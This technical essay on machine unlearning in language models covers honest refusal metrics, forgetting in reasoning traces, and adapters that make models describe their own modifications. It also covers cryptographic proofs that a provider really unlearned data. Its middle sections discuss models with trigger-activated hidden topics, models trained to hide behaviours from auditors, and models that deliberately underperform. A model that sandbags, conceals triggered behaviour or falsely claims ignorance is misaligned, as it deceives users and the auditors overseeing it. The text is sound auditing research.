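Exact unlearning would not necessarily make a model admit ignorance. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) fine-tuned a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on invented authors. Fine-tuning raised its ROUGE score, which measures wording shared with the correct answers, from 0.40 to 0.74 on questions about the authors they later chose to remove. The model could not have known about these people before fine-tuning, so it presumably scored 0.40 with made-up answers that happened to share some wording with the correct ones. A reference model retrained without the data on those people would probably make up answers too.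 A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance therefore has to add a behaviour that the reference may lack.

A model can't easily justify saying "I used to know that, but my developer removed it." If it behaves as if it had never seen a woman's records, it can't distinguish her from someone who never existed. If it can identify her as someone whose records were deleted, it has retained information about the deletion. The provider can mention the deletion in the instructions that accompany every conversation, but then the model is only repeating the provider's claim.

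A model can accurately say "I can't discuss biological weapons" even if it knows a great deal about them, because the statement is not about its knowledge. The most detailed test of honesty after unlearning nevertheless counts such refusals together with "I don't know".

### Honest unlearning and how to measure it

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, set two requirements for honest unlearning. The model should remain as useful and honest as it was on retained knowledge. It should also have lost the target knowledge in the forget set, report that it lacks this knowledge, and continue to do so when asked again. They call a response dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, fabricates a substitute for it, or expresses ignorance but then abandons that position when the question is reworded or under mild pressure.

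They tested nine methods from three families, mainly on the model Zephyr-7B-beta and the biosecurity part of WMDP:

- Refusal training: IDK+AP, which fine-tunes the model to refuse questions about the forget set.
- Feature randomisation: RMU, a refinement of it called BLUR, and ME+GD, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.
- Gradient ascent: gradient ascent itself, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of gradient ascent and NPO with SAM's added protection against recovery.

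Three of their measures apply to questions that the model answers in its own words:

- Rejection rate: RR = questions refused / questions asked
- Stability of refusal: QAMRC = questions refused in both rounds / questions refused in the first round
- Rejection rate after two rounds: RR2R = RR × QAMRC

For example, with the paper's own method, ReVa, the model refused 60.86 per cent of the questions and kept to 74.66 per cent of those refusals in the second round. It therefore refused about 45.4 per cent of the questions in both rounds (0.6086 × 0.7466 = 0.454). Out of 1,200 questions, that would be about 730 refused at first and about 545 refused in both rounds.

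Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions. The choose-IDK rate (CIR) is the share of questions on which the model picks this option. They then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. The choose-other rate (COR) is the share of questions on which the model picks that sentence. If a model chooses "I don't know" because of its meaning, CIR should be high and COR low.

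In the second round of the two-round test, a model can get full marks by agreeing with whatever it is asked. It has to answer yes or no to "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and a "yes" counts as a stable refusal. The program that detects refusals, which Gu and colleagues use in both rounds, also counts a bare "No." as a refusal. By the printed rules, almost any permitted answer would then be stable. But several models' reported stability is below 50 per cent, so the code presumably treats "no" differently. Half of the follow-up questions could instead ask whether the model does know the answer after all, which would expose a tendency to agree.

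The detector matches phrases, including "I don't know", "unable to answer" and "sorry". It had a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent when checked against another language model's labels for 4,000 of the responses, so rejection rates of 1 to 3 per cent are hard to distinguish from zero. The detector also doesn't distinguish ignorance from unwillingness. The replies that Gu and colleagues used to train IDK+AP include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which would be just as true of a model that had forgotten nothing.

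### Results for the three families

The table shows results for Zephyr. Stability is the ratio of the two rejection rates, and the last column shows the number of correct answers to a fixed set of general-knowledge questions. RMU+IDK is RMU followed by refusal training.

| Model | RR | Stability | RR2R | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% | 1,597 |
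| BLUR | 8.76% | 76% | 6.64% | 1,560 |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 87% | 3.10% | 1,496 |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% | 1,512 |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% | 1,592 |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% | – |

Feature randomisation did little harm to the models' general knowledge, but they hardly ever responded that they did not know something. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of cardiovascular risks, the RMU model made up a description. The low stability of the RMU model's refusals means little, because it refused only about 16 of 1,200 questions (1.36 per cent).

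Gradient ascent seriously damaged the models. After NPO, the model answered 53 of the general questions correctly and followed none of the test instructions. Three other models in this family also scored exactly 53, which may be a broken model's default score. SimNPO did better, with 1,332 correct answers.

Models unlearned with these methods also chose "I don't know" most often, but for reasons unrelated to its meaning. On a second model, labelled Llama 3 in the paper's table and Qwen 3 in its text, the NPO version chose "I don't know" on 71.01 per cent of questions and the sentence about the weather on 71.12 per cent. The version trained using NPO with SAM chose each on 57.14 per cent, or four sevenths. Gu and colleagues list seven prompt layouts, so a model that always chose the last option in four layouts and never in the other three would get this figure. The reported standard deviation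 of 49.49 points exactly matches this pattern, so the layout seems to have determined the model's choice regardless of the question.

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options when testing Zephyr, so that a preference for one position would no longer affect the results. Random choice among five options would select any given option 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Picks "I don't know" | Picks the irrelevant sentence | Difference in points |
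|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% | 6.18 |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% | 2.81 |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% | 2.75 |
| GradDiff | 19.71% | 17.88% | 1.83 |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% | 1.59 |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% | 0.90 |

The original model, which still had the knowledge, distinguished the two options best. Unlearning apparently made the models, including the one trained to refuse, worse at using "I don't know" according to its meaning.

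Refusal training hardly reduced what the models knew. The second model's multiple-choice accuracy was 71.09 per cent before IDK+AP and 70.70 per cent after. If the model answers what it knows and guesses among four options otherwise, it knew about 61 per cent of the answers both times. In conversation after IDK+AP, it refused 15 per cent of the questions and kept to about a third of those refusals. Zephyr refused more often after the same training, and its accuracy was also high. Refusals after RMU were closer to the truth because RMU had removed more of the knowledge, but most were withdrawn at the second question.

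### ReVa

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) starts from a model that RMU or a similar method has already altered:

1. Ask the model 20 questions that it could not possibly answer, such as the number of neurons in the brain of a particular John Smith, and instruct it to admit uncertainty.
2. Record its activations at each layer just before it begins to reply, and average them over the 20 questions. This gives a refusal vector r for each layer.
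3. Fine-tune the model so that its activations on the forget set move towards r, while a second loss term preserves its behaviour on ordinary text.

The loss for the forget set is the average over texts and tokens of

‖M(t; x) − c·r‖²,

where M(t; x) is the activation for token t of text x at the chosen layer and c is a scale. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of r. ReVa therefore gives the activations a direction that the model already associates with refusal. It worked best at layer 18 of 32 and took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

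After RMU and ReVa, multiple-choice accuracy was 30.56 per cent. By the same guessing calculation, the model could answer about 7 per cent of the questions without guessing, so most of its refusals were probably true for an ordinary user's purposes. They are less certain to be true for someone with more skill or access. Zhang and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten answers by stressing words in the prompt, and *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found correct answers reappearing in the middle layers of unlearned models.

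The model also refused less often when questioning continued. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues rephrased their questions over five rounds, and the rejection rate fell from 63.98 per cent to 51.52, 41.20, 31.78 and finally 25.49 per cent. A persistent user will usually get some answer, and since the model knows so little, that answer will often be made up. In the multiple-choice test with the special option in last place, the model picked "I don't know" on 3.18 per cent of questions (7.18 per cent in another of the paper's tables) and the irrelevant sentence on 3.50 per cent. It therefore rarely chose "I don't know" from a list, even though it refused most questions in conversation.

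When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original model without RMU, the model kept an accuracy of 64.73 per cent and refused only 2.43 per cent of questions. They call this superficial refusal, although the model hardly refused at all. The result is encouraging in one respect, because ReVa did not teach a knowledgeable model to deny its knowledge. But it doesn't show that an unlearned model refuses the specific questions it can't answer. To test that, a developer could divide the forget set into questions that the unlearned model reliably gets right in shuffled multiple choice and questions that it doesn't, then compare refusal rates. Equal rates would mean that the model refuses based on the topic, not on what it knows.

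### Is inconsistency dishonest?

A dishonest person says something she believes to be false, but a model that says "I don't know" and then answers when asked whether it is sure may only be giving way to pressure, or responding to a change of wording as it does on many other subjects. Because the definition counts fabricated answers as dishonest, it also covers models that have nothing to hide, such as a retrained reference model that guesses at facts it has never seen.

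Gu and colleagues use the word for a practical reason. Users can't see why an answer changed, and a made-up claim about a dangerous drug does the same harm whatever produced it. Gu and colleagues apply their test only to factual or high-risk questions, which should get the same answer each time, and exclude creative tasks. These are good reasons to measure consistency, but "unreliable" would describe the failure more accurately.

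"Dishonest" fits better when a model says it doesn't know something and a different test shows that it does. The stability of its refusals can't reveal this. The original version of the second model kept to 94 per cent of its few refusals while retaining all its knowledge. A model that denied knowing a fact five times in a row, but still knew it, would get a perfect stability score and mislead the user more than a model that changed its answer. Any score for honest refusal therefore needs a separate measure of what the model knows.

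### Written reasoning after unlearning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and these steps may contain information that the answer leaves out. In an example on WMDP from *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), a model's reasoning still contained sensitive content after RMU had removed it from the final answers. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines unlearning in such models as removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the answers.

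Yoon and colleagues measured separately how much a model forgets its answers and how much it forgets its reasoning. They took the 4,000 questions about fictional authors in TOFU and had another language model write a chain of reasoning for each, in the style of DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned their model on these, then made it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model forgot more. To score the reasoning, they matched each original step with the most similar step the model wrote after unlearning, because a model may keep the same steps in a different order. They also had a language model judge how much of the supposedly forgotten information each chain revealed, and *CiPO* (2026) uses nearly the same measure.

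They compared three ways of training the model to say "I don't know":

| What the model learns to write | Answer forgetting, 1% removed | Reasoning forgetting, 1% removed | Answer forgetting, 10% removed | Reasoning forgetting, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" as the answer only | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| "I don't know" as both reasoning and answer | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.246 | 0.200 |
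| Reasoning that ends in uncertainty | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.180 |

With the answer-only method, the model could write most of its old reasoning about an author and then say that it didn't know, because training rewarded it only for the new answer and ignored the reasoning. Anyone who can read the reasoning can see that such an "I don't know" is false. In the 1 per cent experiment, the scores were 0.918 for answers and 0.082 for reasoning. They add up to exactly 1, which is an odd coincidence, but the 5 per cent experiment shows the same pattern, with 0.772 for answers and 0.004 for reasoning.

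The method in the last row, which Yoon and colleagues call Reasoned IDK, best balanced forgetting and general usefulness among the three. They used a language model to write reasoning in which a speaker tries to answer the question, gets confused and gives up, then trained their own model to imitate it. This makes the refusal more convincing, but not better evidence of forgetting, because the model has learned to write like someone who fails to remember. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its reasoning is plausible but not necessarily faithful.

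The written reasoning can still affect the answer. When Yoon and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the questions, answer forgetting reached 0.569 with gradient ascent on the reasoning alone, compared with 0.370 with gradient ascent on the answers alone. This advantage disappeared when they removed more of the questions.

They also prevented the model from reasoning by inserting either an empty reasoning section or a short remark that the question needed little thought. The model trained to write "I don't know" as both reasoning and answer seemed to have forgotten everything after four epochs. Without its usual reasoning, it again gave answers that closely resembled the deleted ones, so the knowledge was still available and its refusal depended on first writing the words it had learned.

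If a deleted fact appears in a model's written reasoning, that is good evidence that the model has kept it, provided the model couldn't have guessed the fact or found it in the question. If the reasoning omits the fact, that is much weaker evidence that the model has forgotten it, particularly if the model was trained on reasoning that omits it. As with probes, the judges' scores should also be compared with scores for a model retrained without the deleted data.

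### Training a model to describe its own modification

"I don't know" concerns what the model contains now. A user or auditor may also want the model to say what its developer changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed a method for this called Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that any of these versions would describe its own change when asked. The training loss is

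L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ ⊕ A),

where Mᵢ is a fine-tuned version, q is the question, yᵢ is the correct description, and ⊕ A means that the adapter is attached. The researchers then attached it to versions that it had not seen in training.

In one setting, each version had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought into its replies only when the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 versions on 270 questions and answers each, and kept 100 of the versions for testing. They asked each one what topic it had been trained on, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, and Gemma3-4B averaged 4.82 and 1.12. Guessing the topic from Qwen3-4B's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An auditor who already knew the code and included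 it in the questions would score 4.73, about the same as the adapter. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead.

In the other setting, each version learned from 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it in any single sentence. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma at recovering the headline. Asking the model to write a story and then summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter helped less where the change was visible in the model's behaviour. The scoring was also generous. The model received 3 out of 5 for reporting that officials had delayed road repairs, when the headline was about officials who diverted library funds to road repairs.

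Goel and colleagues are frank about the failures:

- On Qwen, the adapter for topics scored 1.25 on news and the adapter for news scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores without any adapter.
- A separate adapter trained to report the secret codes found none in 100 attempts on each of five models.
- The test versions mostly had low-rank changes, which alter the weights in a restricted way. When fine-tuning had changed all of Qwen's weights freely, the topic score fell to 2.75, though on Gemma it stayed at 4.58.

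Every change in these experiments added something rather than removing knowledge. The training set also contained no unchanged models, so the adapter never learned to report that nothing had changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the general problem as θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where τᵢ is the change in the weights that the model must describe. This formula allows τᵢ to come from unlearning.

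A developer could try this by unlearning a few thousand topics, training an adapter to name what each version of the model had lost, and testing it on new topics and on an unlearning method absent from training. The test should also include unchanged models and models that had gained the same topics. Otherwise the adapter might pass by detecting that a model's knowledge of Harry Potter had changed, without being able to tell whether it was gained or lost. Cost is not a serious obstacle, since at the prices Goel and colleagues give, the 4,660 topic versions of Qwen3-4B used for training cost about $75 to make, excluding text generation.

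An adapter that could name a deleted person from the altered weights would create a privacy problem, because it would reveal that the person had been deleted. The method is also unsuitable for a model retrained from scratch, because the adapter is designed for changes to weights it already fits.

### Reports of suppressed abilities and lost refusals

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended DIT to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and to a wider range of implanted behaviours. It also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. It could make ten guesses per model and needed only one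 to be correct.

Two of their other tests come closer to removal. Nine models had stopped refusing harmful requests, but only when these were written in a cipher. The investigators' procedure included the right description among its five final guesses 57.8 per cent of the time. The adapter's reports described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

The other test used two models trained to underperform deliberately. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of their responses reported something like this, compared with 15.8 per cent for other misbehaving models that did not underperform. If one model in ten were underperforming, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model was doing so from 10 to about 19 per cent. The two models still had the ability they hid, much like a model that refuses questions it can still answer. An adapter like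 this might therefore be better at exposing a false "I don't know" than at confirming a true one.

Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to the original model from which all the others were made, which in effect served as a control with unchanged weights. The adapter often reported behaviours that appeared in its training examples but that the original model did not have. A description of a change is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with what the same adapter reports about an unchanged model.

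Models can sometimes describe their training without an adapter, but a correct description doesn't prove that they have examined themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen labels. It then became better at predicting what its first word would be, although the training never included that question. The paper attributes this to the model carrying over answers learned for ordinary prompts to questions about itself. A model trained to say "I don't know" could likewise carry that answer over to questions about its own training.

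*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states and found that models with one billion parameters did no better than chance. It warns that reports unconnected to those states could give false assurance.

### Which self-reports can be checked against behaviour

| Self-report | Check | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know this" | Ask for the same fact in other forms, including shuffled multiple choice | Anyone who can query the model |
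| "I can't discuss this" | See whether the model keeps refusing; evidence that it knows the fact would not contradict it | Anyone who can query the model |
| "I now behave in this way" | Look for the behaviour under the conditions described | Anyone who can query the model, if the report names the conditions |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | Suppress or replace the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Someone who can control what the model writes before its answer |
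| "My developer deleted this" | No behavioural test is enough; compare with the deletion records | Someone with access to those records |

When a model says "I don't know" about a real woman, an ordinary user can check whether it lacks information by also asking about several people who don't exist. If the model makes up biographies for all of them but not for her, her name is probably prompting the refusal, rather than a lack of information. If it gives the same answer about all of them, its answer about her is consistent with ignorance, though the user would still need to try other ways of asking.

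When reporting a change to a model, the conditions that trigger the new behaviour matter as much as the behaviour itself. The DIT adapter could reveal that a model's hidden topic was basketball, but not the code that triggered it. Goel and colleagues gave an automated investigator 100 chances to question both the original and the altered Qwen model without the code, and it did poorly at finding the hidden topics. An auditor who received an accurate report without the code could easily test the model, see nothing unusual, and conclude that the report was false.

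## What can an outsider verify when the provider may not be honest?

An auditor who lacks the code that triggers a hidden topic may mistake a true report for a false one. A dishonest provider can also make a false report look true, because it controls the model, the explainer and often the examples that outsiders see. Xue and colleagues also warn that a provider can publish only favorable verification results, since a model may pass one test of unlearning and fail another.

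When a provider may be dishonest, outsiders need some control over the evidence, beyond reading the provider's explanations. They could have the right to choose inputs, access to activations, or cryptographic proof of what the provider computed. Cryptography can prove that a provider ran a stated unlearning procedure or computed an explanation correctly, but not that the procedure removed the knowledge or that the explanation is faithful.

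### Two models with the same explanations

Suppose the harbour operator has one of two models. Model A no longer counts people. Model B still counts them, but only after dark, perhaps because the operator corrected the labels only on daytime footage. The operator shows the auditor two daytime frames, with an accurate explanation of each.

| Frame | Model A: count | Model A: contribution of people | Model B: count | Model B: contribution of people |
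|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, two vans and three pedestrians (shown) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Day, one van and no pedestrians (shown) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Night, two vans and three pedestrians (not shown) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The auditor can't identify the model from these explanations. Let S be the set of inputs the auditor sees and E(f, x) the explanation of model f for input x. If E(A, x) = E(B, x) for every x in S, any rule for judging the model from its explanations must give the same verdict for A and B, so it will be wrong about one of them. If an operator with either model would have shown the same frames, the explanations also shouldn't change the auditor's estimate of which model it is. An auditor who started with a 30 per cent chance of model B should still be at 30 per cent. A better explainer would not help, because people in the frames shown don't affect either model's output.

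Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observed data can't reveal whether a model treats protected groups differently unless we make assumptions about cause and effect, because the answer depends on what would happen if a person's group changed. Their survey cites work in which researchers deliberately made explanations hide a model's discriminatory behaviour. Outputs can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues produced outputs that passed unlearning tests without any internal unlearning in 97.0 per cent of cases for class requests and 97.7 per cent for sample requests.

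Popoola and Sheppard call this barrier permanent. That seems right for an auditor who can only read what the provider supplies, but one who can obtain other evidence may be able to tell the models apart.

### Letting the auditor choose the inputs

A single night-time frame with pedestrians would expose model B. An auditor who doesn't know where to look can test a random sample of the camera's real footage and calculate the chance of missing the problem. If the model still counts people in a share p of frames, the probability that n random frames include none of these is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is about 5 per cent, so the auditor would probably find the problem. If the model counts people in only one frame in 10,000, a sample of the same size would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

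Random frames therefore catch common failures well but often miss rare ones. The auditor should also test deliberately chosen frames, such as night scenes, crowds or pairs that differ by one pedestrian. Even then, a clean result covers only behaviour on inputs like those tested. It doesn't show that the network has lost its internal people detector, or that the model the auditor tested is the one connected to the camera.

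A bank customer is in a weaker position than an auditor. She could check the bank's explanations for consistency, but Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that this requires many predictions and explanations for different applications, which one customer rarely has. She would also have to do all the work of proving an explanation wrong. Many explanations describe the model only in a small region around one application, so if two customers' applications are very different, their explanations can differ completely without contradicting each other.

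### Access to activations

Representation Unlearning Verification, the activation test described earlier, rejected nearly all models in which only the answers had changed. Zhou and colleagues argue that getting round the test would take a provider a lot of effort. The verifier keeps its control images and thresholds secret until the provider has submitted the model, and the provider would have to change several features of the activations for the target data while preserving performance elsewhere. It might have to carry out real unlearning first to learn what the activations should look like. The effort required is a good reason to expect less cheating, but it doesn't rule cheating out.

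The test also relies on conditions the auditor must establish separately. Someone has to run the submitted model on a system that reports its activations faithfully. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the provider deploys the model it submitted. The auditor also needs the real original model. If the provider supplies both models on the day of the audit, a difference between them doesn't show that either was ever in service.

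### Why the weights can't show which data were used

Even full access to the weights would not show which records the provider used in training. Here is a model with a single weight, w, that learns to predict the average of some numbers. If the loss for each number x is ½(w − x)², one training step on a small batch is

w_new = w − η(w − x̄),

where η is the learning rate and x̄ is the average of the batch. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.5, the batch (2, 6) gives a new weight of 2. So does the batch (3, 5). If the 6 belongs to someone who has asked the provider to delete her data, a weight of 2 doesn't show whether the model learned from it.

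*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to neural networks. Networks usually learn from the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. Training with or without a particular record can therefore produce the same final weights. If unlearning only requires weights that training without the record could have produced, a provider could sometimes meet the definition without changing the model.

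A training log doesn't fully protect against a dishonest provider. The log that Thudi and colleagues consider contains the model's weights at successive steps, the data used at each step and the training settings. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the recorded weights. Such logs were originally meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model, since someone who stole the finished model would lack the intermediate weights and struggle to invent them. But a provider that only pretends to unlearn already has those weights, and it might still pass the check after changing the data listed for a few steps.

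Researchers disagree about how easily a provider could forge a training log in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forged logs leave far larger errors than honestly repeating the training does, often by several orders of magnitude, so a strict verifier could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under an assumption about the data, a randomly drawn record has a vanishingly small chance of being able to replace another in a forged log. A working replacement is therefore unlikely to arise by chance unless the dataset contains duplicates, but someone could still construct one deliberately.

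An outsider can still use the weights to show that unlearning failed. If a model can produce a deleted ten-digit number that appears nowhere in the retained data and follows no pattern, it almost certainly learned the number from the deleted record. Failing to extract the number doesn't prove that unlearning worked. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only a provider's claim to have run a particular procedure, and they suggest using verifiable computation to do so.

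### Committing to a model

Verifiable computation usually begins with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that the provider computes from the model's weights and publishes. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it.

A provider that commits to its model before it receives a deletion request can't later present a different model as the original. A second commitment after unlearning fixes the new model before the auditor chooses any test inputs. Readers can then check that all the evidence concerns the same two models.

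A commitment to a model doesn't reveal the model's weights. Changing one weight in the sixth decimal place produces a completely different commitment, so two different commitments are no evidence of unlearning. To show that unlearning took place, the provider has to prove how it got from one model to the other.

### Proving that the provider ran the procedure

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) designed a protocol for verifying unlearning when the provider may not be honest. It uses SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), which are short proofs that a computation gave the stated result. The verifier can check these proofs without seeing the private data used in the computation. The protocol also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. It is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

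1. The provider and its users agree on three functions: one to initialise the model, one to train it and one to unlearn. They also agree on the settings, which can include a random seed.
2. The provider initialises the model with an empty list of training records and an empty list of deleted records. It publishes hashes of the model, the training state and both lists, with a proof that it followed the agreed initialisation.
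3. When users contribute data, the provider trains the model and publishes new hashes. It proves that it used the agreed training function, that none of the new records is on the deleted list, and that the deleted list has not changed.
4. When users ask for deletion, the provider runs the unlearning function and moves their records from the training list to the deleted list. It publishes new hashes and proves that it carried out both steps correctly.
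5. The provider gives each of these users a proof that her record is on the deleted list. No record can be on both lists, so hers is no longer on the training list.
6. Users check the proof for every later update. If the provider put a deleted record back, it could not produce a valid proof.

The proof in step 5 is simple because the deleted list is a hash chain. Each link is a hash of the previous link and the next record, so the last link depends on every record in the list. A user starts at her own record, recomputes the links that follow, and checks that the last one matches the published hash.

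Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of both proving that it deleted a record and later training on that record. This guarantee depends on the security of the hash function and the proof system, not on the provider's honesty, so it is much stronger than any comparison of heatmaps.

The protocol was tested on linear regression, with three passes over 100 records of ten features each and a request to delete ten records. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the weight changes that the deleted records directly caused during training. Optimisation-based unlearning is a form of gradient ascent.

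| What the provider proves | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Optimisation-based unlearning | 53 s | 20 s |

A proof of optimisation-based unlearning takes the least computation but gives the least assurance about forgetting. It shows only that the provider ran the procedure, so it would be valid even if a language model still gave the deleted answer in different words. A proof of retraining shows that the new model never learned from the deleted records.

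The main obstacle for larger models is the amount of computation a proof requires. Eisenhofer and colleagues needed 24 minutes to create a proof of training for a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, or about 50 weights. They did not try to optimise the proof system, and faster systems will help. But according to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving even moderate-scale training still takes orders of magnitude more computation than proving a model's individual outputs. A full proof of retraining is therefore far from practical for a large language model.

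Providers can reduce the work involved by asking users to trust a third party. An independent auditor could check the proofs for everyone, or the provider could run the training inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of what it computed. Users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention problems with limited memory, support for graphics processors, and attacks that extract information from the hardware.

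The protocol also has a weakness that better hardware won't fix. It labels each record with its owner's identity, so it counts the same photograph submitted under another name as a new record. An outsider could find the match in a public log of contributions, but couldn't tell whether the provider had put the photograph back or a second person had honestly submitted her own copy.

### Who chooses the random batches?

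A provider that can choose the random parts of training could prove that every calculation was correct and still preserve some of the deleted data's influence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that the provider could do this by selecting batches of retained data that push the model in nearly the same direction as the deleted data did.

One proposed remedy is to choose the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces numbers the provider can't control and a proof that the provider computed them correctly. Users of the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore shouldn't let the provider pick the random seed alone, since it could try many seeds and keep the most convenient one.

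Random batches can't help when the retained data include a duplicate or near-duplicate of the deleted record, because any batch containing it will affect the model in much the same way as the deleted record would. Wang and colleagues therefore require the provider to prove how closely each record's effect on the weights resembles that of the deleted record, and they flag close matches as suspicious. A match doesn't prove cheating, though. If two people photographed the same event and only one withdraws her picture, the provider may be entitled to keep the other, and someone has to decide whether it should.

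*zkUnlearner* also supports the kind of request that the harbour operator received. The provider commits to a table of bits, one for each piece of data, and proves that it trained the model with the pieces switched off by those bits left out. A bit can control a whole record, a class label or a single feature. The operator could remove the pixels that show pedestrians, keep the vans in the same frame, and prove that it retrained on the result. Other data owners would not learn which pieces it had removed, or how many. The proof wouldn't show that the operator had marked every pedestrian correctly, so an auditor would still need to inspect a sample of the frames.

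### Proving that the provider computed the explanation correctly

A bank that proves how it trained a model can still publish a false explanation of that model. It could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or adjust the explainer's settings until a discriminatory decision looked harmless. *ExpProof* addresses both problems for LIME, an explainer that fits a simple linear model to predictions for slightly altered copies of an input.

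The bank first commits to its model's weights. It also commits to the explainer's settings or makes them public. When a customer submits an application, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation is correct without revealing the weights. The proof covers each stage of LIME:

- The altered copies of the application depend on two random numbers. The bank commits to one in advance and the customer supplies the other, so the bank can't choose convenient copies.
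- The prediction for every copy comes from the committed model.
- The linear model fits those predictions almost as well as possible.

In the last part, the bank supplies the finished linear model and a lower bound on the error that any linear model could achieve, so it does not have to prove every step of its search for the best one. If the model has an error of 10.02 and the bound is 10.00, its error is within 0.02 of the best possible, however the bank found the model.

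Yadav and colleagues tested *ExpProof* on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For small neural networks with 16 units in each hidden layer, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half. Checking it took 0.12 seconds and the proof was 13 kilobytes, so a customer could check one on almost any device. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the proof system required, reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Larger models would require more computation from the bank, because the proof includes a prediction for every altered copy.

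A correctly computed explanation may still be unfaithful. Suppose a model gives a score of +1 when two features have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. To explain an input where both features are zero, LIME fits a linear model to copies of the input spread evenly around that point. Neither feature has a consistent effect alone across these copies, so the linear model gives both a weight of about zero, even though together they determine the score completely. *ExpProof* would produce a valid proof that this misleading explanation was computed correctly.

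An explanation can also be correct but give the customer no useful information. If her application is far from being accepted, the model may reject all 300 copies, leaving LIME no differences to explain. For this case, Yadav and colleagues developed BorderLIME, which searches for a nearby application with the opposite outcome and explains the model's behaviour there. Its proofs took 0.30 seconds to check and 4.85 minutes to create, compared with 1.17 minutes to create for ordinary LIME. Yadav and colleagues measure quality by the share of nearby points on which the linear model and the real model agree. This measure can miss the problem that BorderLIME solves, because a linear model that always predicts rejection would score 100 per cent where every nearby application is rejected.

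Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* can't detect when a developer has trained a model to make biased decisions but give harmless-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of training. Someone would still have to examine the training procedure, because proving that the developer followed it doesn't show that it was fair.

For unlearning, the bank could use the method to explain both its original and its unlearned model. If it kept the same two random numbers, both explanations would use the same altered copies, so random sampling would not cause any difference between them. The customer could then reliably compare LIME's explanations of the two models, though the comparison would still have all of LIME's limitations.

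### Is the committed model the one in use?

A bank could prove that it had unlearned a customer's data from one model and keep making decisions with another. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem outside their protocol. *ExpProof* addresses part of it, because its proof shows that the decision a customer receives and the explanation for it come from the same committed model.

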